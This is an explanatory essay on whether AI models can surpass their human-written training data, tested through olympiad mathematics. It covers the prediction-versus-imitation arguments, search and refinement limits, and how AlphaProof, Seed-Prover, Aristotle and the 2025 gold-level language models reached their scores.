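# Olympiad mathematics as a test of whether AI models can exceed their human-written training data

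## The supposed limit of human-written training data

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by people. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers then train most commercial models with reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the model's attempts at tasks and makes successful attempts more likely. People have long asked whether a model that starts from human writing can reason better than the writers did. The author ceiling is the claim that it cannot reason better than the best of them.

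Mathematics is a convenient place to test the claim, since a proof is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it. The usual test is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, where AI systems reached silver-medal level in 2024, gold-medal level in 2025 and perfect scores in 2026. Whether these results settle the question depends on what "better" means, and on how much of a winning proof came from the model and how much from a person or program selecting it from many failed attempts.

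### The argument, and what prediction demands

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a forum post that rebuts the author ceiling, first sets out the case for it. According to that case, a future model ("GPT-N") could predict the text on the internet perfectly just by modelling the people who wrote it, so training does not push it towards any knowledge or skill that people lack. In one example, nobody can prove certain very hard theorems, so their proofs do not appear online and a model never has to find them in order to predict what does appear.

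David Silver and Richard Sutton, known for their work on RL, hold a careful version of this view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that imitating people "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. One reason they give is that developers have used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. Another is that new theorems are not in the text yet. In their thought experiment, an agent trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on that of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got from one to the other by testing their ideas against the world, which imitation leaves out.

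The claimed limit applies only to imitation. Silver and Sutton expect RL to get past it, and their main example is AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind program behind part of the 2024 silver-level result. They also warn that RL has its own limit when the reward is a human rater's opinion, because the agent cannot then discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. A medal for a system trained with RL is still consistent with their view. It would be evidence against the limit on imitation only if the base model already had the ability, which a contest score alone cannot show.

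The best-known reply is that predicting a writer can take more skill than being one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, makes this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), using the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer only has to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the primes has to factor the product, which is far harder for large numbers. Yudkowsky gives several similar examples. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper means predicting the outcome of an experiment that the scientists ran because they could not predict it themselves. Predicting exactly which mistake someone will make takes more skill than making it. Writers also spend hours on passages that the model has to predict word by word, with limited computation for each word.

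That last case fits mathematics well. A published proof may leave out weeks of failed attempts, and a good predictor would have to anticipate the next trick from the lines above it.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* makes a similar point with chess. The internet might contain many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A model that predicted the moves well would have to play at Stockfish's level, even though people posted the games. Text that people post also contains a lot of information about the world beyond themselves.

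Yudkowsky concludes that the training task "is harder than being an actual human", and several commenters under his post objected to that step. Perfect prediction is harder than being human, but no real model predicts perfectly, and predicting tolerably well might be easier than being human. The lowest conceivable error tells us little about the error a particular network will reach. The objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after the model passes human level. That claim is enough to refute the argument for a human-level limit as stated, because the argument depends on that reward stopping. It leaves open whether any model has passed human level. Yudkowsky grants in his own first example that GPT models will not factor large numbers, however much the objective would reward it.

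### Averaging out the authors' mistakes

Another argument against this limit applies even to ordinary text. If many people each make different mistakes, a model that learns from all of them might keep what they agree on and lose the rest.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked this out for chess. They first prove that the author ceiling holds for an idealised model that imitates the players perfectly. Trained on positions where a randomly chosen player picked the move, this model learns the average of all the players' habits. If it then draws its moves from that average, its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which cannot be higher than the best player's score.

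A model that imitates players can outplay them if it selects its moves differently. Language models have a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model picks each option as often as its probabilities indicate, and close to 0 it almost always picks the likeliest one. Suppose each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes one of nine equally common blunders. At temperature 1, the imitator also finds the best move 40 percent of the time. Near 0, it almost always finds it, because each blunder has a probability of only about 7 percent. Low temperature works like a vote among the players in which the most common move wins.

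To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on Lichess games between players rated below a cap. The training data contained the moves as text, without the board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which is consistent with weak players doing reasonably well until they make one blunder.

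The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play above that level. The proposed explanation is that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but the same relation does not hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Stronger players agree more and tend to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated data, though they could measure this only in positions that occurred often enough. They also state that their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

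I would expect voting to help less with proofs than with chess moves.

A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, so many players choose the same one. But the majority's answer is no guide to writing a proof, because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match line for line, and most writers would fail on a hard problem.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, covers more than voting. It distinguishes three ways a model can outdo its sources and tests them on a set of facts about fictional entities, with simulated experts who each know part of the set.

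Denoising works like a majority vote among experts. A model trained on data from 100 experts, who each had only 20 percent of the facts right, answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it scored close to a single expert.

Selection applies when a vote among experts would fail because they share misconceptions. It works if people write more about what they know. For example, a lawyer comments on law more often than a cryptographer does, so the model picks up the lawyer's answers to legal questions. Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts, selection requires a positive correlation between how much more one expert writes on a topic than the other and how much better that expert is at it.

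Generalization means combining facts known to different experts. For example, one expert knows who founded a town, another knows where that founder was born, and the model works out where the town's founder was born. Of the three, this is the most similar to solving a new olympiad problem, which requires combining known tools in a new way. But linking two facts is much simpler than writing a three-page proof, and the experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

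### Three meanings of "exceed"

These replies defend different claims. A model may beat the typical author, as a chatbot that can discuss both cryptography and international law already does through breadth. It may beat the best author at the task the authors were attempting, as the chess model capped at 1000 did. Or it may produce something no author had produced, such as a proof of an open conjecture. The author ceiling is the claim that a model cannot beat the best author, while most of the excitement about superhuman mathematics is about producing something new. An olympiad score is not good evidence about whether a model can do either, because of how the contest works.

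Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), each country sends up to six contestants, none of them yet at university. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours, and may use only writing and drawing instruments. Each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. Contestants must write proofs, so a correct final answer without an argument earns little. Team leaders and host-country graders assess every script separately against a marking scheme, then agree on a score.

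Roughly half the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so about one in twelve wins gold. Gold went to 72 of 630 contestants in 2025 and 55 of 666 in 2026, according to the counts in Myers's *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026). The score needed for gold varies with the problems, and was 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes the usual mix as two easy problems, two medium and two hard, though even the easy ones are beyond most high school students.

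Perfect scores are much rarer. Dawn (2025) reported that five contestants had one in 2025. At least six had one in 2026. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) lists three on the Chinese team, MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) names two Americans, and another was British. There cannot have been more than eleven, because a score of 38 ranked twelfth. The hard problems account for most of the differences between contestants' scores. Britain tied for eighth place out of 117 teams that year, and four of its six members scored zero on Problem 3.

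The IMO is useful as a test of AI because its problems are new. Countries must submit problems that no other competition has used, the organisers keep them secret until the contest is over, and team leaders must report any shortlisted problem they recognise. Other contests are less strict. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) point out that 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, an American contest that asks only for numerical answers, closely resembled problems already online. A model that solves a new IMO problem has probably not memorised the solution, though it may well have seen every technique the solution needs.

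The problems are new to the model, but each country submits its problems with solutions. Before the 2026 contest began, someone in Luxembourg, Ukraine, Russia, Switzerland, Latvia or Taiwan had solved each problem on the paper. An olympiad score therefore cannot show that a model has produced something no person had produced before.

A gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows that a model can beat the typical author in its training data, but even a perfect score is little evidence that it can beat the best one. The maximum is 42 points, which five teenagers scored in 2025 and at least six in 2026, so a model can only tie with them. Those teenagers are also not the best authors in the training data. Huang and Yang count 11 former IMO gold medallists, including Terence Tao and Maryam Mirzakhani, among the 34 Fields medallists since 1990. These 11 medallists did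 the work that won them the Fields Medal years after their olympiads, and without a four-and-a-half-hour limit.

A model may still be remarkably fast and reliable at this level. Some of the proposers might not be able to solve all six problems, from six countries, in two mornings. Doing so would be a reason to call the model a very strong contestant, but it would not show that the model had exceeded the people who wrote its training data, which is what the author ceiling rules out.

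### Where a correct proof comes from

An AI system's correct proof could have come from any of three sources, and it would receive the same score in each case.

The model may have written the proof in a single attempt, with no outside help. The success rate of such attempts is called pass@1. The attempt can be very long, and the model may try and discard several ideas, as a contestant does on scrap paper.

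Alternatively, the system may have made many attempts at inference time, when a trained model works on a problem, and chosen among them. In best-of-n, the system draws n independent attempts and submits the one that a selector ranks highest. A system that submits only one answer may still have chosen it this way. Epoch AI reasonably treats the single submission allowed to the 2025 systems as a sign of reliability, but this is the reliability of the whole system, including the selector.

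The selection may also have happened earlier, during training. In RL, the model makes many attempts at practice problems, a verifier judges them, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. The verifier can be a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean), a trained model, or the same model given a different prompt. Developers also save versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the ones that do best. By the day of the contest, such a model may need only one attempt because it made its failed attempts during training, months earlier. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more.

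Repeated attempts help a lot when success is uncommon but not extremely rare. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 5 percent, 64 attempts have about a 96 percent chance of including a correct proof. At a rate of one in a million, only about one in 15,600 sets of 64 attempts would include one. RL faces the same difficulty, because there is no success to reinforce on a problem that the model never solves in practice.

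A correct proof is also useful only if the selector finds it. If 5 percent of attempts are again correct, 1,000 attempts produce 50 correct proofs and 950 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 80 percent of correct proofs and 1 percent of wrong ones would accept, on average, 40 correct proofs and 9.5 wrong ones, so about 81 percent of the accepted proofs would be correct. If it accepted 30 percent of wrong proofs instead, it would accept 285 wrong proofs along with the same 40 correct ones, and only about 12 percent of the accepted proofs would be correct.

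The table extends both calculations to harder problems.

| Success rate of one attempt | Chance that 64 attempts include a right proof | Accepted proofs that are right, if 1% of wrong ones pass | Accepted proofs that are right, if 30% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 81% | 12% |
| 1% | 47% | 45% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 7% | 0.3% |
| One in a million | 0.006% | 0.008% | 0.0003% |

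As the third column shows, the same verifier can look excellent on moderate problems and be nearly useless on very hard ones, because many more of the proofs it checks are wrong. Proof assistants are appealing largely for this reason, since their false-accept rate is close to zero as long as the formal statement matches the original problem.

Running a fallible verifier several times can catch more wrong proofs. Huang and Yang accept a proof only if their verifier, a language model instructed to look for errors, passes it five times out of five. If the five verdicts were independent, the lax verifier above would pass only 0.24 percent of wrong proofs, and the share of accepted proofs that are right would rise from 12 to 88 percent. It would also reject two thirds of the right proofs. However, one model's verdicts on the same proof are unlikely to be independent, since the model may miss the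 same error every time. Huang and Yang say that their verifier seldom misses a critical error, but they give no measured rates.

### What choosing can add, and what revising can add

Even with a perfect selector, best-of-n can multiply the success rate by at most n. If a single attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is at most n times p. If each doubling counts as one bit, as in information theory, the gain is at most log2(n) bits. This is because the selector contributes only the number of the winning attempt, and it takes log2(n) bits to write down a number between 1 and n.

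Choosing among 64 attempts provides at most 6 bits of information. Raising a one-in-a-million success rate to near certainty takes about 20 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of attempts needed, so 20 bits require around a million attempts and a perfect judge to choose among them.

Real pools of attempts sometimes contain no correct answer, at least outside mathematics. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, drew 16 answers from a model for each of about 24,000 questions about medical images. Depending on the set of questions, between 18 and 38 percent had no correct answer among the 16, so no selector could have picked one.

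Refinement, which means revising an attempt in response to criticism, is not subject to the same limit. The limit assumes that every attempt is sampled from the same distribution, the model's output given only the problem. A revision is sampled from a different distribution, because the model is also given its previous draft and a list of that draft's flaws. A proof that the model would almost never write given only the problem can become quite likely after the right criticism.

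Suppose a proof has four steps and a model gets each step right 5 percent of the time. It writes a complete correct proof once in 160,000 attempts, so the chance of getting at least one in 64 full attempts is about 1 in 2,500. If a critic checks each step as it is written and has the model retry any wrong step, the model finishes the proof about 40 percent of the time with 64 single-step tries in total. The model itself is no better than before. The gain comes from the critic's feedback on every step, whereas best-of-n only selects among finished attempts.

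Zhang, Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for checking parts of an answer. In an idealised pool of 64 candidates that differ in their answers to six yes-or-no questions, six checks, one per question, are enough to identify the right candidate. Checking whole candidates one at a time takes 60 checks to be more than 95 percent sure of finding it.

All of this assumes that the critic judges steps correctly. The critic is often the same model with a different prompt, so it adds no outside knowledge, and refinement helps only to the extent that the model is better at spotting bad steps than at avoiding them. Errors also compound across steps. If the critic in the four-step example accepts 80 percent of correct steps and 1 percent of wrong ones, each accepted step has an 81 percent chance of being correct, and the finished proof has a 43 percent chance. If it accepts 30 percent of wrong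 steps instead, about one finished proof in 4,400 is correct.

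## AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof, one of the two Google DeepMind programs behind the 2024 silver-level score, avoids the problem of a fallible critic by writing its proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* sixteen months after the contest, describes the system and reports its success rate at four computing budgets. Comparing these rates gives a fairly direct measure of how much search added to the trained model.

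### Proving as a one-player game

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user enters commands called tactics. One tactic might split a claim into two cases, and another might apply a known inequality. After each tactic, Lean displays what the user may assume and what is left to prove. When nothing is left, a core program called the kernel checks the finished proof. Users rely on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people have written in Lean.

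AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is the current state of the proof, a move is a tactic, and the game ends when Lean confirms a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. Each tactic loses one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

AlphaProof combines a neural network with a search program. The network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It takes the current state of a proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. The search program tries these tactics in Lean, builds a tree of the resulting states, and mostly explores the branches that look promising. This design comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself.

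AlphaProof changes AlphaZero's search to suit proofs. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, every part needs a proof, so the search tries the part that looks hardest first. AlphaProof also has no opponent, so it can keep extending one tree until its search budget runs out, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move and wait for the reply.

### Training on eighty million statements

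The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. Up to this point it had learned only by imitation, like the models that the author ceiling is about.

For the next stage, RL, the prover needed many different statements to practise on, but people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind adapted Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of its general language models, to translate ordinary problems into Lean, a process called automatic formalization. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model then practised on problems that already had an expert translation. Whenever AlphaProof could prove that the model's translation was equivalent to the expert's, DeepMind added the model's version to the training examples, which eventually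 numbered about 70,000.

The translator turned roughly one million problems into about 80 million formal statements, many of them mistranslations. On a test set of 50 IMO problems, its first translation was correct for 60 percent of the problems overall, but for only 33 percent of those in combinatorics. AlphaProof could still practice on the mistranslations, because each was a definite statement that it could try to prove or disprove.

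During RL, a scheduler picks a statement and assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it, with equal probability. It favours statements that AlphaProof solves on some attempts but not on others, and it allows more search after failures. Lean checks whatever the search finds. The network then trains only on the successful proofs, which makes it more likely to suggest their tactics in later searches. This stage took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and automatic formalization took about 100,000 more.

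Training greatly reduced the amount of search AlphaProof needed. By the end of training, it solved about 30 percent of past IMO problems with 300 simulations each, where a simulation is one pass down the search tree. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search, so selection during training produced a gain that selection at inference time had not matched at the budgets they tried.

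### Training on the contest problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof resumes training after it has received the problem. This is called test-time reinforcement learning.

First, Gemini writes variants of the problem AlphaProof is trying to solve. A variant may be a special case, a generalisation, a lemma that could help, or an analogous problem. The prompts draw on 791 examples of problems paired with variants. Another program systematically alters the problem's hypotheses and goals. Promising variants become starting points for further variants, for up to 15 rounds. The process yields hundreds of thousands of different Lean statements for a single problem.

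AlphaProof then runs its main training loop again, on the target and its variants together. It proves some of the easier variants, trains on those proofs, moves on to harder variants, and keeps retrying the target until it proves it or the budget runs out. People similarly try small cases before the general problem, and Hubert and colleagues cite the mathematician George Pólya, who recommended this.

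This makes it hard to separate searching for a proof from learning to prove. Normally, a model's weights stay fixed at inference time, and extra computation only allows more or longer attempts. Here the weights change after the problem is known, so the network that finds the proof is different from the one that existed when the contest began.

The limit on best-of-n does not apply to AlphaProof, because each variant it proves can shift the distribution from which it samples later attempts. A sequence of tactics that the network would almost never have generated on the first day may be quite likely by the third. Like refinement, this method uses feedback to improve later attempts, but the feedback changes the network's weights instead of its prompt. The feedback also comes from Lean, which checks proofs much more reliably than a second language model does.

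### What each budget added

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, which experts had translated into Lean by hand. They also used 189 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. They break the IMO results down by subject in their supplement.

| Budget per problem | IMO, all | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | Putnam |
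|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved a third of the IMO problems with the smallest compute budget. It solved another quarter only with more computation, up to 360,000 times as much. Even the smallest budget includes a search, so the table does not show how often the network would succeed if it wrote a proof in one go, without searching.

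It is also unclear from the table how much test-time RL helped, because there is no search-only result at the larger budgets. Increasing the search budget 360-fold, from 2 TPU minutes to 12 TPU hours, raised the IMO solve rate by 10.5 percentage points, or about 1.2 points per doubling. Test-time RL at 500 TPU days used 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search and added 14.6 points, or about 1.5 per doubling. If search had kept improving at its earlier rate, it would have reached about 56 percent at 500 TPU days, not far below the 58.3 percent that test-time RL achieved. Search might well have levelled off before then, which would mean that test-time RL accounted for more of the gain.

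The budgets are averages over all the problems, and AlphaProof stops working on a problem once it has a proof, so the hardest problems used more than the average. At 500 TPU days each, 258 problems come to about 129,000 TPU days, which is more than the main RL stage of training used. This is technically the inference budget, but most of it went on further training.

### The 2024 result

The team froze AlphaProof's training and settings before the IMO released its 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Problem 5, one of the two in combinatorics, was so awkward to express that they failed to translate it on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved, so the hand translation probably made little difference to the score.

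Four of the five problems ask for an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. The system needs a proposed answer before it can write the statement in Lean. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidates for each problem, and the right answer was among them every time. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. This eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 percent of those to Problem 2, but only 7 percent of those to Problem 6, the hardest.

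AlphaProof took two to three days of test-time RL to solve each of the three problems, while human contestants had nine hours for all six. The time it needed had little to do with how hard people found the problem. It took days to solve Problem 1, which is rated 5 (very easy) on MOHS, olympiad coach Evan Chen's difficulty scale, where 50 is brutal. It also took days to solve Problem 6, the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved.

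AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind program, solved Problem 4. Mathlib lacked so many concepts of school geometry that many olympiad geometry problems were impractical even to state in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that deduces facts about a diagram. If the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests an extra point or line. For Problem 4, the program added a point that created several pairs of similar triangles. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it solved the problem in 19 seconds once it had the formal statement. It could solve 83 percent of the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor.

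The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, judged the proofs under the IMO's marking rules. They gave full marks to all four, for a total of 28 points. Gold started at 29, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it. The total fell one point short partly because AlphaProof submits either a complete proof or nothing, while a student can earn a point or two for partial progress. AlphaProof scored zero on both combinatorics problems.

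Gowers called one of the constructions "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". But AlphaProof's score also depended on human work. People wrote its pretraining text, the million problems behind its practice statements, and the Mathlib theorems that its proofs use. DeepMind's staff also added about 100 elementary theorems and some custom tactics. People also wrote the contest problems and their first solutions.

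During the main RL stage, 90 percent of AlphaProof's training material consisted of its own proofs and disproofs. Hubert and colleagues also removed from the practice set problems that closely resembled the test problems. A model can evidently go well beyond the formal proofs it first imitated if it has a reliable way to check its proofs and makes a very large number of attempts.

### Seed-Prover and Aristotle at the 2025 olympiad

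Two other Lean systems eventually solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built the first, Seed-Prover, which writes whole proofs instead of one tactic at a time (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It starts each attempt with lemmas, and any it proves can still be useful if the full proof fails. It then revises the attempt using Lean's error messages and its own summary of what it has tried.

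Seed-Prover has three compute settings. The light setting allows 8 to 16 attempts with up to 8 to 16 revisions each, which takes an hour or two and produces about as much text as 64 to 256 independent proofs. This was enough to prove Problem 2 of the 2022 olympiad. Without revision, Seed-Prover needed 8,192 attempts to prove the same problem, at least 32 times the light setting's equivalent, so revising attempts worked better here than choosing among finished ones.

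The medium budget adds separate rounds of revision for lemmas that Seed-Prover fails to prove. On a larger set of 657 Putnam problems, it raised the number solved from 201 to 331.

Under the heavy budget, Seed-Prover first proposes 5,000 conjectures about the problem and tries to prove or disprove each one at the light budget. That step alone could take as much generation as 320,000 to 1.28 million complete proofs. Over several days it collects thousands of proved facts and uses a few hundred of the best in its attempts on the main problem. Facts it had rarely managed to prove often turned out to be crucial. This resembles AlphaProof's use of variants, except that Seed-Prover adds the new knowledge to the prompt and doesn't change the weights.

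At the 2025 olympiad, experts again translated the problems by hand, and a language model proposed candidate answers. ByteDance's geometry program solved Problem 2 in two seconds. Seed-Prover solved Problem 5 at the medium budget and Problems 3 and 4 at the heavy budget, all before the IMO committee's deadline of 18 July. It solved Problem 1 at the heavy budget after the deadline. The four solutions completed by the deadline are worth 28 points, and gold required 35 that year, so any claim to gold depends on the late proof.

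Harmonic, an American startup, built the second system. *Aristotle* (Harmonic, 2025) describes a step-by-step tree search like AlphaProof's, guided by a model with more than 200 billion parameters. A second component writes a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into short lemmas, and translates them into Lean. The search then tries to prove the lemmas. If the theorem is still unproved, the system keeps the lemmas it has proved and proposes new ones.

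Aristotle also retrains during the contest, but on records of its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas rather than on variants of the problem. Harmonic reports that, before the olympiad, this retraining let Aristotle solve hard problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget. The AlphaProof results lack this comparison, although Harmonic gives no figure for it.

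Aristotle solved every 2025 problem except the last. Harmonic's staff translated the statements by hand, Lean checked the proofs, and Harmonic published the proofs online for anyone to run. The system ran many copies of the lemma pipeline in parallel and repeated its revision loop many times, but Harmonic does not report the number of copies or the total computation. This makes it much harder than for AlphaProof to judge how much of the result came from repeated attempts.

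Aristotle's proof for Problem 4 shows why Lean's checking helps. The ordinary-language argument confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. Translating it into Lean exposed the error, and Aristotle fixed it while keeping the main idea. A human grader might have missed the error or deducted marks for it.

Aristotle's proof of Problem 1 was unlike most of the human proofs that Harmonic had seen. Most people use an obvious fact about how many sides of a triangle a line can cross. That fact is tedious to prove in Lean, so Aristotle took a more algebraic route. An unfamiliar proof may therefore have more to do with what is easy to prove in the formal language than with special insight.

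### AxiomProver in 2026

Axiom, another American startup, developed AxiomProver, which *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026) describes as an ensemble of many agents that write Lean. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the company received the December 2025 Putnam problems from an official proctor as each half of the exam began. AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve within the exam time and the other four over the following days. One problem concerned the centre of the circle through three points, and AxiomProver solved it without a separate geometry program.

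*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the open-source system Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all twelve problems, like AxiomProver, and that a newer version of Seed-Prover solved eleven.

The evidence for Axiom at the 2026 olympiad is much thinner. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), relaying a report by the news agency AFP, names Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, as the source of the result. Das wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the problems to four leading AI models, including Axiom's, and that all four scored 42 out of 42. The report omits who marked the proofs and how much computation the models used.

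Das also isn't a neutral tester. Menlo Ventures led a $200 million investment in Axiom in March 2026, according to Aditya Mehta's article *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. The score has less authority than marks from the IMO's own graders, though it may well be right, given how AxiomProver did on the Putnam.

### Where these systems fall short

Combinatorics was the weak subject for both AlphaProof and Seed-Prover. AlphaProof solved 20 percent of the IMO combinatorics problems at its largest budget, compared with more than 70 percent in algebra and number theory. Seed-Prover solved 7 of 14 past IMO combinatorics problems and 30 of 100 problems in a separate combinatorics test set. Translation may be part of the reason. Combinatorics problems often describe a new game or arrangement that Mathlib does not define, and AlphaProof's translator translated only a third of them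 correctly. AlphaProof may have had much less good practice material in combinatorics, so its low score does not necessarily mean that it lacks a kind of reasoning the subject requires.

Even when the formal statement matches the original problem, a finished Lean proof doesn't record how the system found the answer. One reader raised this about Problem 2 of 2024 in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread started by Wieser (2025), one of the paper's authors. Gemini had already guessed the problem's only solution, the pair (1, 1), and the Lean proof starts from that answer.

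Another reader asked why a chart in the paper marks the same problem as unsolved when the paper includes AlphaProof's complete proof of it. No one had replied in the thread by the end of February 2026. The chart may show the later benchmark tests rather than the contest. If so, AlphaProof solved the problem in July 2024 but failed on it in a later run, and one contest would be weak evidence of how reliably a system can repeat its result.

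Hubert and colleagues write that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups, and that taking several days over a problem shows the need for more efficient methods. They also point out that contest problems use a fixed set of known concepts. Research mathematicians often have to invent new concepts and judge which ones are worth pursuing, and AlphaProof was not trained to do either.

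Long research-level proofs can be difficult for these systems even when they have a human proof to follow. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a rival system whose developers gave Aristotle two research papers to translate into Lean. On the first, Aristotle ran for more than 40 hours and left two gaps, both at the deepest points of the argument. On the second, it ran for more than 24 hours and produced 24 lines, leaving the single theorem unproved. The rival system completed both. Its developers had an interest in a test that favoured their own product, but Aristotle's own reports on the two runs recorded the same gaps.

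## The 2025 gold medals of Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The best-known results from the 2025 olympiad came from two language models, one from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI, that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Each scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Neither company used Lean, so each needed another way to tell good proofs from bad ones, and neither has fully described its method publicly.

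### The same score from different graders

Both models solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6. They worked from the official problem statements in two 4.5-hour sessions, and each company put forward one answer per problem. Of the 630 contestants, 26 did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Since 72 contestants won gold, another 46 tied with the models.

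Google's entry was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model works on several ideas at once. IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the criteria they use for students (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and called the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. The IMO checked only the answers, not the system or process that produced them.

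OpenAI hired its own graders for its experimental model. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, team member Alex Wei says that three former IMO medallists from outside the company graded each proof and agreed on every verdict. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that the official marking guideline is not available outside the IMO and that nobody can claim a medal without it. In a post reproduced in Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, he noted that losing a single point would have meant silver.

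Luong is right that OpenAI's medal is unofficial, but the proofs are probably sound. OpenAI posted them unedited for anyone to check, and Epoch AI examined both companies' solutions and found no logical gaps. OpenAI's proofs are much harder to read than Google DeepMind's because the model wrote in clipped notes, like a rough draft, a style Wei called "a little atrocious".

### What the companies disclosed

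Luong and Lockhart say that "parallel thinking" let Gemini explore several solutions at once and combine them before answering. This could mean best-of-n, refinement or a mixture of the two. Google also gave this version extra RL on theorem proving and other multi-step problems. In Ars Technica's *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, Luong says that models rewarded only for correct final answers often reach them through incomplete reasoning. Google therefore trained this one with full written solutions.

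Google also gave the model a curated set of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. These additions may not have mattered much, since Vinay Ramasesh, a Google DeepMind researcher, said that Deep Think earns the same score without any IMO-specific material. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports his claim but does not give the marks for that run.

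OpenAI's core team of three spent about two months on the final stage of the work. They used reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, where a program can't simply compare the answer with a known one. They also let the model think for hours instead of minutes. Sheryl Hsu, a member of the team, told Scientific American that the extra time brought surprising gains on internal tests. The model had no internet access or mathematical software.

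Noam Brown, the third member, said in the Sequoia Capital interview that the team had scaled up parallel computing with a "multi-agent component", but he declined to describe it. His colleague Jerry Tworek had written that the team used no evaluation harness, meaning no outside program steered the model. Both statements can be true if the model itself coordinated the parallel work, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

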